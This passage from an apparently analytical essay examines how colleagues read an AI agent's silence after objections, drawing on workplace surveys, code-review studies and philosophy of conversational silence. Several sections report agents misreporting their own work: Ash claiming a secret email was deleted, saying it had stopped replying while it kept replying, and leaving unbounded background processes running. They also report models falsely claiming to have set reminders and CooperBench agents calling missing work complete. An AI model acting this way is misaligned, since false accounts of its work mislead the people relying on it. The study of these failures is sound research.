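Microsoft employees answered a more systematic set of questions for Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* The researchers interviewed 22 employees, drew up a list of 75 qualities of a great co-worker, and then invited 20,000 employees to take a survey in July and August 2026. They kept 1,534 valid responses. Of these respondents, 732 rated the qualities for a human co-worker and 802 rated them for an AI, with identical wording and a five-point scale from "detrimental" to "essential". The researchers sorted the qualities into 11 groups by how respondents had rated them. Five of the groups bear on what happens after a post:

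| Qualities in the group | Average importance in a person | Average importance in an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Owning the outcome, backing the team, sharing credit | 4.29 | 3.82 |
| Staying with the work, taking genuine ownership of the result | 4.28 | 3.91 |
| Sound judgment, follow-through, keeping track of the task | 4.23 | 4.43 |
| Thorough and transparent work, openness to challenge, self-correction | 4.21 | 4.34 |
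| Availability, relevant knowledge, candour, pointing to the right expert | 3.98 | 4.35 |

Respondents wanted ownership mainly from people. They wanted a human co-worker to answer for the consequences and to keep supporting the work after delivering it. Many thought an AI couldn't fill that role at all. In 59 percent of the written explanations of their ratings for these qualities, respondents to the AI version said that accountability had to remain human.

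Respondents wanted follow-through, meaning carrying a commitment through to completion, about equally from people and from AI. They wanted availability and responsiveness more from AI than from people. Interviewees already counted these among AI's strengths, and one described a language model as "obviously always there when you need it".

The survey also measured, on a five-point scale, how much working with AI had felt like working with a co-worker. For each step up the scale, respondents rated the first group in the table about 0.11 points more important for an AI. The groups containing follow-through and availability showed no reliable link. Their ratings were already high, which left little room for a link to appear, but the result still makes the distinction between participant and tool less clear. Someone who thinks a tool owes nobody anything may still expect it to respond, as people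 expect a lift to come when they press the button. If Priya thinks of the agent this way, she'll also wait for a while, though she may be quicker to conclude that something is broken.

These ratings show what respondents wished for, and wishing for an available AI is weaker than expecting a particular agent to answer a particular objection. Respondents were also thinking of AI tools they had used themselves, many of them presumably assistants that answer every prompt while the user watches, whereas Priya is objecting to someone else's agent. Experience with such assistants might lead her to expect an answer in a thread too, but the researchers didn't ask about that.

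They did ask what counts as good or bad practice when a co-worker uses AI on work that reaches you. In 216 of 991 usable answers (22 percent), respondents wrote that the sender should understand the work well enough to explain it and answer for it. One rejected the excuse "I dunno, [AI] generated it." The question was open, so the share who would agree if asked directly is probably higher. This expectation is close to the philosophers' duty to defend a claim, except that it falls on the person who passes the claim on. The agent sent the 10:00 post directly, so nobody passed it on, but by the same reasoning Dana should answer for it.

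People can demand an explanation only from someone they can find. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers, including bank staff who had to explain loan decisions that software had made. A customer whom the software turns down can ask a banker why. Priya has only the name of an agent, so she doesn't know whom to ask.

### Liv in nine group chats

The *Tool-to-Entity* paper studies Liv, a personal agent that its first author, Borges, built in February 2026 and added to nine group chats with his friends, seven on WhatsApp and two on Signal. The groups had roughly 15 to 20 human members in total. Borges and Gill draw on two months of use, about 16,000 messages from six of the groups and Borges's private chat with Liv, and written answers from 12 group members.

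Each of the six groups developed its own norms. In one, Borges asked every member by name whether they were comfortable with the agent, but members of other groups were not asked. A Portuguese-speaking group became shy when Liv arrived. Another group existed only to try to break the agent. Members had to work out for themselves whether they could tell Liv to be quiet and whether it was rude to ignore its messages. One member asked it for gossip, partly out of concern about personal information, and was reassured when it showed some limits.

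A friend in the Portuguese-speaking group was hurt when Liv didn't react to a photo of her baby. She asked Liv why it hadn't, since he was very cute and already had two little teeth. In Schegloff's terms, Liv's reaction was "officially absent". This is the clearest case in these studies of a person holding an agent to the standard for a human member of a group.

None of the 12 respondents called Liv just a tool without qualification. One maintained that it was "still a bot" but agreed that it was "one of us". Borges and Gill suggest that people like this classify an agent both in what they say about it and in how they behave towards it, and that the two classifications needn't match. They acknowledge that their evidence also fits a simple sliding scale. Either way, asking colleagues whether they consider an agent a tool may be a poor way to predict whether they'll wait for its reply.

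Borges built Liv, sells a commercial version of it, and coded the messages and answers alone. The respondents are his friends, and people who declined to join a group with Liv in it or quietly left aren't represented. Friends who share baby photos have different expectations from colleagues discussing a payment system. The variety in what people expect probably does carry over to workplaces, because a public channel brings together people from teams with different habits. Priya may come from a team whose agent answers everything, while Dana's team knows that its agent doesn't read the replies to its posts.

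Expectations can differ between two agents in the same chat. When someone in one group called up Meta AI, a general-purpose assistant, a member told it "you're excused, please leave", while Liv, Borges's own agent, remained welcome. This is a single incident, and Borges is not a neutral observer of how people receive his agent.

### Names, manner, speed and borrowed accounts

Borges and Gill attribute Liv's standing to six features: a human name, a picture, an entry in Borges's phone contacts, a personality modelled on his, membership in group chats, and memory. Borges added them to one agent over a few weeks, so the study can't separate their effects.

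Experiments can test whether a more humanlike design changes what people expect of an agent. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), participants rated the most humanlike version of a chatbot 0.39 points higher for being "humanlike" than the least humanlike version, but they didn't find it significantly more competent or intelligent. The effect varied by country, with increases in Brazil, Germany and the United States. If a more humanlike design doesn't change what people think a chatbot can do, it may not change whether they expect it to answer an objection either.

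Other researchers varied the name along with other cues. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) called its chatbot either "David" or "bot#156" and measured trust and perceived risk. *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) used "Jamie" or "AI-Bot-002" and tested whether people would help the chatbot. Neither experiment measured whether participants expected replies. People probably expect more answers from a "David" than from a "bot#156", because a human name suggests that somebody is there, but this is an inference.

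An agent's position in the conversation may matter as much as its name. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 18 pairs hold discussions over video with an agent that could speak. In one arrangement, the agent sat at a virtual table and could speak at any time. In a second, it sat away from the table until someone invited it in, and in a third, it was in a separate room that each person could visit alone. When the agent shared their space, the pairs examined its contributions more critically but also felt social pressure to engage with it. The arrangements also differed in how much control people had, so the agent's position may not fully explain the results. The pressure also concerned people's duty to respond to the agent, as with the unwanted meeting. Still, a post in a thread resembles a seat at the table because it appears among colleagues' messages,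 and it stays there after the session ends.

People prefer fast replies, which may also keep them talking. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), 54 participants talked with virtual agents that took 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds to respond. Of these participants, 57 percent liked the fastest best and 61 percent liked the slowest least. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) compares online discussions with and without AI participants. In the all-human discussions, 63 percent of people who posted received no reply, compared with 27 and 21 percent in the two versions with AI. People who got a reply within five minutes usually posted again, while those who got one later had typically left.

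Neither of these experiments tested whether quick replies teach people to expect more quick replies. To test that, researchers would have to let an agent answer quickly for a while and then have it stop. People who posted again after a quick reply may have come to expect another, as the ten-times rule for online silence suggests, or they may have still been on the page.

An agent that posts from its user's own account probably raises expectations the most. The reader has no reason to think of software, so whatever the reader expects of Dana applies in full. For its first few days in group chats, Liv had no phone number and took part through Borges's messages, with a prefix to mark its words. A separate number solved that problem, but members still couldn't tell whether Borges had asked for a given message, had set up a standing instruction that produced it, or had nothing to do with it.

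One of the Microsoft employees interviewed complained that an AI assistant had sent messages on their behalf without mentioning it, and some of those surveyed considered it bad practice to let an agent act unattended in someone's name. Choudhuri et al. didn't test whether coworkers wait longer for an answer to such a message, or think worse of the account's owner if they get no answer.

### After the agent stops reading

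No known study tests what colleagues expect of an agent once it has stopped reading a thread. Team Agent stayed in its teams' chats, and the agent in the video discussions was available throughout, so these studies provide evidence only about how people treat an agent that is still running.

*CoworkerBench* (2026), which evaluates AI agents as co-workers, counts it as a failure when an agent signs off hours before its shift ends, so that later messages and questions reach "an empty desk". The test's designers set this standard, and the test doesn't measure what the people who send those messages expect.

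After a service outage, one of Liv's friends wrote to the agent, "just checking you're okay", and later explained that they would never have sent such a message to an app that had crashed. The friend knew the agent well enough to notice the interruption, and responded as people do when a friend goes quiet. Priya may have no such history with Dana's agent.

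## What silence after an objection means

An unanswered objection is a challenge to an agent's post that receives no reply and leads to no visible change. Priya's 10:40 message about refunds is an example. The agent could have answered her without replying by cancelling the 17:00 task where she could see it. Cancelling it in a scheduler that only Dana can open would have protected the refunds but left Priya waiting for an answer.

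An objection counts even if it is unlikely to succeed. *The Duty to Object* (2018), by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, defines objections as assertions added to a conversation to correct the record. The objector only has to want their dissent noted, so Priya's message counted as an objection as soon as she posted it.

### Four readings of the same silence

Priya can explain the silence in four ways, and they call for different actions before 17:00.

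| Reading | What has happened, if the reading is right | What Priya should do |
|---|---|---|
| Not seen | The objection never reached the agent or anyone responsible for it | Find a person some other way |
| Seen and accepted | The agent is dropping its plan without announcing it | Nothing, or check that the task is gone |
| Seen and rejected | The agent considered the refunds and will go ahead | Argue, or find someone who can overrule it |
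| Passed to someone else | A person, probably whoever runs the agent, is looking into it | Wait for that person |

"Not seen" is correct because the agent never received the objection, but it isn't the most obvious interpretation. Priya gave a reason that anyone responsible for payments would take seriously, so at 10:45 she probably assumes the agent has accepted it and goes back to work. By mid-afternoon the agent's post is still up and unedited, and she may start to think the agent rejected her point or never saw it. The earlier she changes her mind, the better the chance of saving the refunds.

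Tom assumes the agent or its operator will deal with the objection, so he writes nothing. He might put a thumbs-up on Priya's message to show that he agrees with her, but she could mistake it for a sign that someone is dealing with the problem.

Dana, by contrast, doesn't know that there is an objection. Suppose she looks at the agent's log at four o'clock and finds no errors or questions. She concludes that her colleagues saw the plan and accepted it, and she lets the task run. She is wrong because someone did object in the channel, and the agent's log doesn't show it.

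People can also misread a silence when a person is on duty at the other end. *Jira AI Assistant* (2025), a post by brian.lee on the forum of the software company Atlassian, describes an IT help desk connected to a Slack channel. An AI assistant offers to turn an employee's question into a ticket, the record that support staff work from. The staff's responses on the ticket appear in the Slack thread, but the employee's replies in the thread don't reach the ticket, so the staff missed some of them.

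That employee has much better evidence than Priya that somebody is reading, because a member of staff has just written to them in the same thread, so "not seen" is probably the last explanation they would think of. This account comes from one customer's post in February 2025, which nobody answered, so it's unclear how many help desks had the problem or whether Atlassian meant the connection to work that way.

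### From silence to agreement

Priya's first assumption, that the agent saw her objection and accepted it, has a philosophical argument behind it. Sanford Goldberg defends it in *Conversational Pressure* (2020), and Klieber (2024), in *Conversational silence, reconsidered*, reconstructs it in order to criticise it. With the steps separated, it goes roughly like this:

1. The exchange is a conversation in the philosopher Paul Grice's sense, meaning a cooperative exchange with some common purpose.
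2. People in such a conversation are entitled to expect cooperation from each other.
3. Rejecting an assertion silently is uncooperative, because it hides the disagreement and may leave others with a false belief.
4. Someone made an assertion publicly, and the audience was "manifestly silent".
5. Nothing about the situation defeats the expectation that people will voice disagreement.

The speaker may then assume by default that the audience hasn't rejected the assertion, unless there is evidence to the contrary. Goldberg goes further, arguing that because an audience either accepts an assertion or doesn't, the speaker may take silence as acceptance. Where people are exchanging information meant to be reliable, he argues, the speaker may also assume that the silent party believes the assertion.

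In the thread, Priya asserts that the job also issues refunds, and the agent is the silent audience. If the argument works, she may assume that the agent now believes her. She would probably also assume that it will leave the job running, but the argument doesn't support that. An agent could accept that the job issues refunds and still decide that the double charges are worse.

The first premise was true for about a minute. The agent's post invited a response, and colleagues shared its purpose of stopping the double charges. Under Grice's principle, each participant should contribute what the conversation requires at that stage, and after 10:01 the agent couldn't contribute anything. Even Goldberg finds, in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Online 'Conversations'* (2021), that social media exchanges between people who are reading rarely qualify as good conversations. A work channel has more of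 a common purpose than social media, but the premise needs checking in both.

According to Lackey (2018), in *Silence and Objecting*, Goldberg derives the entitlement to expect cooperation from a social practice that is widespread and recognised enough for participants to hold each other to its standards. People have such a practice with each other, but there is hardly a common one with agents, because products differ so much in which messages they respond to. One may develop, especially since the Microsoft employees surveyed rated availability as more important in an AI than in a person. For now, Goldberg's premise is doubtful for agents.

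The third premise doesn't apply to an agent that isn't reading, because it has no disagreement to hide. This causes a problem in Goldberg's next step, which moves from "hasn't rejected" to "has accepted". That step is fairly small between people who have both heard a remark, but Dana's agent never received Priya's statement. The modest conclusion that the agent hasn't rejected it happens to be correct, but is no use to Priya. If she goes on to conclude that the agent has accepted it, she is wrong, and she stays at her desk because of that mistake.

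Goldberg changed the wording of the fourth premise between versions. In the unpublished paper that Lackey quotes, the audience is silent after an "observed assertion". Dana's agent observed nothing, so that version gives Priya no entitlement. The 2020 version requires only that the speaker made the assertion publicly, which Priya did. The result then depends on what "manifestly silent" means. The agent qualifies if the phrase means that everyone can see there was no answer, but not if it means that the audience is evidently present and not speaking. The two readings give the same result at a dinner table, but they often differ in a thread, where people can see that no one replied without knowing whether anyone was there.

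Goldberg could reply that all this belongs under the fifth premise. He recognises two general ways to defeat the expectation, which are that the exchange isn't really a conversation or that the silent party has reasons that outweigh the reason to speak up. Klieber lists his examples, which include a hearer in a huge crowd who can't easily show a reaction, a topic too trivial to argue about, and a setting in which objecting has serious costs. An agent that has stopped running is a bit like the hearer in the crowd, except that it can't react at all. But the expectation lapses only where there is adequate evidence of such a condition, and Priya has none. On Goldberg's account, she may well be entitled to her assumption and still be wrong. Being entitled to it matters if someone later blames her for not following up with the agent, but it doesn't solve the problem with the refunds.

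Lackey thinks the trouble is more general. People stay silent because they are saving their objections for something more important, because they have less power than the speaker, because of temperament or culture, because silence has several conventional meanings, or because they are tired and busy. Others usually can't tell which is the cause. She argues that a defeating condition should pick out something unusual, and these are all ordinary. Goldberg's supporting quotations don't persuade her either. Martin Luther King Jr. called silence a betrayal to get people to speak out about Vietnam, and he wouldn't have needed to if people normally voiced their disagreement.

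Her argument is stronger for agents than for people. A colleague in a meeting has at least heard what you said, even if you can't tell what they think of it. When agents receive only messages that mention them by default, an agent that hasn't received a reply is working normally, so it makes little sense to treat "not reading" as an exception.

Some silences do communicate disagreement. In one of Klieber's examples, Ruth tells her father over dinner that she is getting married, and he looks at her and her partner for an uncomfortably long time. None of Goldberg's defeating conditions applies, yet no one at the table would think he approves. Alessandra Tanesini argues in *Eloquent Silences* that when a silence communicates something, it usually signals that the exchange has gone wrong, not that the silent person accepts what was said. But Ruth knew that her father was there and had heard her.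 Priya knows neither of these things about the agent, so she has no better grounds for thinking that it rejected her objection than for thinking that it agreed.

She has some reason to suspect that the agent never saw the objection. Aikin's review of *Voicing Dissent* describes Knowville, an imaginary community that Goldberg uses to motivate his view. Its members always speak up when they doubt something said in their presence, so silence there is good evidence that nobody has doubts. Many assistants have a different but equally regular habit of responding to every message that reaches them, whether or not they agree with it.

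The more reliably an agent answers the objections it reads, the more likely it is that an unanswered objection went unread. As an invented example, suppose an agent reads 90 percent of the threads it posts in and replies to 95 percent of the objections it reads. Out of 1,000 objections, it never reads 100, and it reads the other 900 but leaves 45 of them unanswered. The agent therefore missed 100 of the 145 unanswered objections, or 69 percent. If it replied to only half of the objections it read, 550 would go unanswered, and it would have missed just 18 percent of those. Colleagues who have seen an agent reply to everything all week could reasonably apply the same reasoning when it leaves an objection unanswered.

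### When an agent counts silence as consent

In its 10:00 post, the agent announced that it would switch the job off "unless there is a problem". This put its colleagues in the position of the silent audience and made their silence a condition for going ahead. People do this too. Klieber mentions organisations where a proposal passes if nobody objects. This presumably works because the members know the rule beforehand and where to send an objection.

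Contract law is much more reluctant to treat silence as agreement. CALI's *Silence as Acceptance*, a lesson for American law students, teaches that silence is almost never acceptance of an offer. There are exceptions, for example when somebody takes a benefit after a reasonable opportunity to reject it and knows that the other side expects payment. A person can't create consent just by declaring that silence will count as consent. Williston explains in *Silent Inaction With Intent To Accept* that the silence remains ambiguous even when the offer says this. The agent's post isn't a contract offer, but silence after it is ambiguous in the same way, because a colleague who says nothing about the retry job may approve of the plan or may not have opened Slack.

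All of Lackey's reasons for silence apply to the people in the channel. Somebody who has corrected three agents this week may not want to become known for it. A contractor may hesitate to contradict the payments team's software. Many people are also busy. Lackey quotes the anthropologist Takie Sugiyama Lebra, who writes that silence during group decisions in Japan can be polite agreement or disagreement, and that even native speakers may be confused about which it is.

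Goldberg and his critics agree that those in charge are especially likely to misread silence. Sam Berstler's review of *Conversational Pressure* explains that Goldberg thinks people under oppression have no obligation to voice disagreement, but that the dominant party may believe they do and take their silence for assent. Goldberg's chapter *Silence Misinterpreted* uses this to defend his view against the objection from oppression, by arguing that the entitlement to read silence as acceptance helps explain what is wrong with silencing people. Most offices are far from oppressive, but an operator whose agent never hears complaints could still easily conclude that everybody is content, when some people have decided that complaining isn't worth the trouble.

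Lackey also holds that the duty to object is greater for people with more power or expertise, because their objections are more likely to change minds and they risk less by objecting. If so, one person's silence can be better evidence than another's. Suppose Priya maintains the refund system. If she had read the post and said nothing, that would have been a fair sign that refunds were safe. Silence from thirty people who have never worked on payments would have added very little.

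These considerations suggest what has to be true before an agent can reasonably treat silence as consent:

- The people who would know about a problem have seen the post.
- They have had enough time to respond.
- Objecting is easy and doesn't cost them much.
- An objection would reach whatever program is going to carry out the plan.

The reason for a colleague's silence matters more when the stakes are higher. If the agent proposes to rename a folder, and anyone can change the name back, it hardly matters whether the colleague agreed or wasn't paying attention. It matters more if the agent proposes to stop refunds for an evening, because that affects customers who aren't in the channel and can't object.

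The agent allowed enough time in Dana's case. It waited seven hours, slightly longer than the ten-times rule gave for Priya's team, and Dana replied within the first hour. Her reply shows that at least one of the right people saw the post, but nobody knows whether the others did.

Only the last condition on the list failed. The scheduled task would have run at 17:00 whatever anybody wrote, so it was not really treating silence as consent. The condition in the post was a kind of promise, but nothing in the scheduler implemented it.

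An agent that checks the thread before acting can still misread it, because an objection changes the meaning of everyone else's silence. At 10:30, Tom's silence was weak evidence that he had no problem with the plan. After Priya objected at 10:40, he had a new reason to stay quiet, because she had already said what needed saying. People who agree with Priya have little reason to repeat her, so an agent that finds one objection and thirty silent colleagues would be wrong to treat this as a large majority in favour.

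### Silence in code review

Software projects keep unusually good records of objections and what followed them. On GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, contributors propose changes through pull requests, which the project's maintainers can discuss and then merge or reject. If a reviewer finds a fault, the contributor is supposed to reply or add a commit, which is a saved revision of the code. Coding agents now submit many pull requests.

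Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, examined 33,707 proposals by agents in 2,807 projects. They call it "ghosting" when maintainers rejected a proposal that had received human feedback and no further commit followed that feedback for more than 14 days. They found ghosting in 3.8 percent of 2,364 proposals with human feedback, or about 90 proposals.

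| Agent | Proposals | Merged within a minute | Ghosting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 42.9% | 10.0% |
| Claude | 523 | 2.9% | 3.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | 5,017 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

These rates are hard to apply to a case like Priya's. Dao and colleagues counted commits, not replies, so an agent that defended its code well but changed nothing would count as ghosting if the maintainers then rejected the proposal, while one that pushed a useless commit without addressing the reviewer's point would not. The records also don't show whether the silence was the agent's or its operator's, since somebody may have had to forward the feedback or start a new session and may not have bothered. It is also unclear what the 3.8 percent is a share of, because Dao and colleagues describe the group in one place as proposals with human feedback and in another as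 rejected proposals with human feedback.

They also acknowledge that they left out proposals that were still open. That excludes the closest equivalent of Priya's situation, in which a reviewer has objected, the agent has said nothing, and nobody has closed the proposal. The true rate of abandonment could therefore be a good deal higher. The proposals also date from the first seven months of 2025, before the current generation of agents, so newer models and newer ways of connecting them may have raised or lowered the figures.

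The paper describes the problem in much stronger terms than its data support. According to the abstract, agents "frequently fail" at refining their work in response to feedback, and a later passage calls them "fragile in iterative loops (10% ghosting)". The 10 percent is the rate for Codex alone, and the overall rate is 3.8 percent. Dao and colleagues also write that human contributors typically handle this back-and-forth "with ease", but they didn't measure ghosting in proposals by humans, so 3.8 percent could be higher or lower than the human rate. People abandon proposals too. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, cite earlier research in which proposals stalled because contributors ran out of time or interest, or because the maintainers never responded.

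A more useful finding for somebody writing an agent's instructions is that proposals with a plan were less likely to end in ghosting, while large changes across several parts of a project without a plan were more likely to. This is a correlation, and operators who ask for a plan may also be more likely to come back and read the comments.

*Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) gives a rough comparison of agents and people on a related outcome, rejection for inactivity. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues read the discussions of 654 rejected proposals, 109 from each of five agents and 109 from people. They attributed 7.5 percent of the agents' rejections to inactivity, compared with 2.8 percent of the people's. Nearly all of the difference comes from Devin, at 32.1 percent. The other four agents averaged about 1.4 percent, lower than people, but that comparison is based on only six rejections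 for inactivity among the four agents and three among people.

Devin's figure is high because it can close its own proposals when nothing happens. In one case it wrote, "Closing due to inactivity for more than 7 days." Devin was waiting for the humans and took their silence as a reason to withdraw, whereas Dana's agent took silence as a reason to act. If Devin misreads a week of silence, somebody has to reopen a proposal, which is a much smaller problem than stopped refunds. The maintainers might still be annoyed, since a week is not long for volunteers, and a proposal they meant to read on Sunday may be closed by then.

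Automatic closing may also explain why Devin has the lowest ghosting rate. Dao and colleagues presumably counted a proposal as ghosted only if it stayed open without a commit for two weeks after the feedback. A proposal that Devin closes after one week would then not count, even if Devin never dealt with the reviewer's objection.

Maintainers are often silent themselves. Nakashima and colleagues found no explicit reason for rejection in 69 percent of agents' rejected proposals and 62 percent of humans'. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) found that 228 of 600 rejected agent proposals had closed without meaningful human involvement. They attributed only nine rejections to an agent misunderstanding or not following a reviewer's instructions. That count probably misses some cases, because they gave each proposal a single main reason. If an agent ignored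 a reviewer and its code also failed the tests, they could have listed the rejection under the tests.

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that maintainers did not neglect agents in particular. Across all the projects they studied, 61 percent of agents' proposals received no review, but in projects that had proposals from both agents and humans, the figure was 29 percent for agents and 35 percent for humans. Many of the reviews in these shared projects came only from other software, with no human reviewer for 58 percent of the agents' reviewed proposals and 53 percent of the humans'.

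Duma and colleagues also sorted the comments that humans wrote, by matching words and phrases. In the shared projects, 26 percent of human comments on agents' proposals were commands to an AI tool, such as telling it by name to fix something, compared with 1.6 percent on humans' proposals. The sorting method makes these percentages approximate, but the gap is too large for that to explain. Reviewers seem to have adapted to software that responds when they name it and tell it what to do. Priya wrote to the agent as she would to a person, without naming it or giving it a command.

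Some agents do revise their work after criticism. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected 364 merged proposals by agents and found 28 in which a reviewer gave feedback and the agent alone made the revisions. In another 28, reviewers added their own commits before merging. The agent alone made the revisions in 13 of Copilot's 49 merged proposals, 14 of Devin's 107 and none of Codex's 167. All but two of Codex's proposals were merged with no visible feedback or human commits. That fits with its high ghosting rate, though operators may simply have used Codex for changes they intended to merge without discussion.

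These counts don't show what proportion of objections agents answer. Peralta and colleagues looked for revisions only in merged proposals, and a proposal is less likely to be merged if the agent ignores its reviewers. None of these studies measures the proportion directly. To do that, researchers would have to take every comment in which a human challenged an agent's work, including comments on proposals that are still open, and check whether the agent replied, revised the code or did neither. They would also need to know whether each comment had reached the agent.

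In more recent work, Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds with AI-generated code than with code written by people. More rounds could mean that agents respond well, or that reviewers have to repeat themselves. Rahman and colleagues also surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Respondents didn't reject AI-written proposals as such, but said their effort in a review depended partly on whether the contributor responds and whether an identifiable person will maintain the code after it is merged. A reviewer who gets no answer from an agent may therefore put less effort into the next review, and the agent's later mistakes may draw no objection.

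## How an agent's commitments go stale

Dana's agent promised to switch off the retry job at 17:00 unless there was a problem. Researchers on multi-agent systems call this kind of promise a commitment and define it by four parts. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments*, write it as C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent), which means the debtor commits to the creditor to bring about the consequent if the antecedent holds. In this example, the agent is the debtor and its colleagues in the channel are the creditors. The antecedent is that nobody reports a problem before 17:00, and the consequent is that the job is switched off.

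A commitment is stale if colleagues still rely on it, or the agent still acts on it, after later events have changed or cancelled it. This section also covers two close relatives, so there are three cases:

- The agent promises something that no process will carry out, as when it writes "I'll follow up" and never runs again.
- The agent makes a promise that it could keep, but a reply that it doesn't read changes the conditions.
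- The agent states a fact, and later events make it false.

### Promises with no process behind them

*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "empty commitment" for a promise of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or settings can carry out. For example, a chat assistant without a scheduler may answer "Sure, I'll remind you at 9 am", but it won't be running at 9 am. The agent may lack a tool for the act, nothing may restart the agent at the right time, or the act may be up to someone the agent can't instruct ("a colleague will call you back"). Anyone who knows the agent's configuration can tell that the promise is empty as soon as the agent makes it.

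Tang and colleagues gave 293 requests, such as a reminder to pay the rent, to four small open models and to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. When the small models had no tools and no information about when they would run, they failed in 45.9 percent of responses. In 37.2 percent they made an empty promise, and in 8.7 percent they claimed to have done something they hadn't, such as setting the reminder. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4 percent and usually told the user that it couldn't do what they asked.

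GPT-6.1 Sol also graded all the responses, including its own. It was too strict compared with human graders, but even if every disputed failure was a grading error, the small models failed in at least 31.5 percent of responses. About half of the requests came from templates written for the test, and these produced failures roughly twice as often as requests adapted from voice-assistant commands.

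Tang and colleagues tested two instructions meant to stop models from promising background work. The milder one only states facts, such as "You run only when the user sends a message." It cut the small models' failures to 25 percent when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. The stricter one includes the rule "Never promise a later action you have not scheduled." It cut failures to about 5 percent without tools, but by only 4.4 percentage points with a scheduler, where the models also more often refused to set reminders that they could have set.

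In a third fix, an automatic checker flagged faulty replies and the model rewrote them. This cut failures by 12.5 points with few extra refusals, and it worked better with a scheduler. The rewriting made the replies honest but didn't schedule anything.

Dana's agent would probably pass this checker, because it promised an action at 17:00 and scheduled one. The checker only looks for a call to the right kind of tool and doesn't compare the call with the wording of the promise, so it would miss that the condition "unless there is a problem" was empty.

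*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), describes six better-equipped agents that ran around the clock on their own virtual machines, with email accounts, memory files and access to the chat service Discord. For two weeks, partly in February 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to make them fail. A "heartbeat" prompted each agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needed attention, and agents could also schedule their own tasks. They could therefore in principle keep a promise to follow up, but scheduled tasks often failed to start, partly because of software bugs that a later version addressed.

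Some agents misreported what they had already done. A researcher gave an agent called Ash a made-up password to keep secret, then asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so with her approval it reset its own email setup instead and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner then checked the mailbox on the provider's website and found the email still there. Ash had only lost its own access to the mailbox. Shapira and colleagues found the same gap between reports and actions elsewhere. In one case, a researcher pressed an agent to leave a server, and the agent announced over a dozen times that it was done responding but kept responding.

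A process can also outlive the request behind it. In one test, a researcher asked an agent named Ash to write the time into a file and watch whether the file went out of date. Ash started two background programs with no condition for stopping and reported "Setup Complete!" When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly warned that they would waste resources and that the processes would be hard to stop later. But it left the two existing programs running and offered to build a bigger version. In another test, a researcher told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages. They were still doing so nine days later, and Flux had scheduled a task to check for new messages indefinitely.

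These cases show that such failures happen, but not how often, because the researchers were looking for failures and didn't try to estimate rates. The damage was also modest, as the nine-day conversation used about 60,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel. Nobody had told the two agents when to stop. In another attempt, Ash watched its files for about three minutes, found no more changes and stopped properly. Still, a background program with no end date keeps carrying out the agent's commitment even after everyone has forgotten asking for it.

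Agents break promises to each other as well. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks in which each agent added one feature to the same program. The agents worked on separate copies of the program and could message each other. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25 percent of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that added both features.

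The researchers reviewed 50 failed attempts and attributed 16 of them (32 percent) to agents that didn't do what they had promised. One agent told its partner that it would add a check at lines 100 to 104. It later reported the work as complete, but the check was missing when the researchers combined the two agents' copies of the code. The partner couldn't have known, because it had no access to the first agent's copy. Each message reached the other agent immediately, so unread replies can't explain these failures. The finding is limited to models from 2025, and the 32 percent is a share of failures, so it doesn't measure how often agents break their promises.

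The recipient can sometimes notice a broken promise early by watching the agent that made it. Pereira and colleagues' software does this by counting the actions that bring the agent no closer to the goal, and it detected nearly all abandoned commitments in a set of simulated planning problems. The method requires a record of every action, though, so it wouldn't work for Priya, who can't see what the scheduler does.

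### What each party can infer

Priya and the agent disagree about the shutdown because they have received different messages. Computer scientists worked on this problem well before language models. King, Günay and colleagues (2017), in *Tosca*, describe a method for systems in which the parties share no memory and learn things only from messages. Each party stores the messages it has sent or received and works out the state of a commitment from those alone. A commitment can have five states, which they illustrate with a purchase:

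| State | Meaning | In the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Created | The debtor has made the commitment | The merchant sends the customer a quote |
| Detached | The condition has come true, so the debtor now owes the action | The customer pays within ten units of time |
| Discharged | The debtor has done what it owed | The goods ship within five units of the payment |
| Expired | The condition didn't come true in time | The customer doesn't pay within ten units |
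| Violated | The condition came true, but the debtor didn't act in time | The goods don't ship within five units |

Two parties who have seen different messages can infer different states, and some differences matter more than others. In earlier work, Chopra and Singh required that whenever the creditor infers that a commitment is active, the debtor must infer it too. King and colleagues extend this alignment condition to all five states:

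- If the creditor infers that the commitment is created, detached or violated, the debtor must infer the same.
- If the debtor infers that it is discharged or expired, the creditor must infer the same.

The condition is deliberately asymmetric because a creditor who expects something the debtor doesn't know about will be disappointed, while it causes no trouble, at least in a purchase, if the debtor knows of an obligation before the creditor does.

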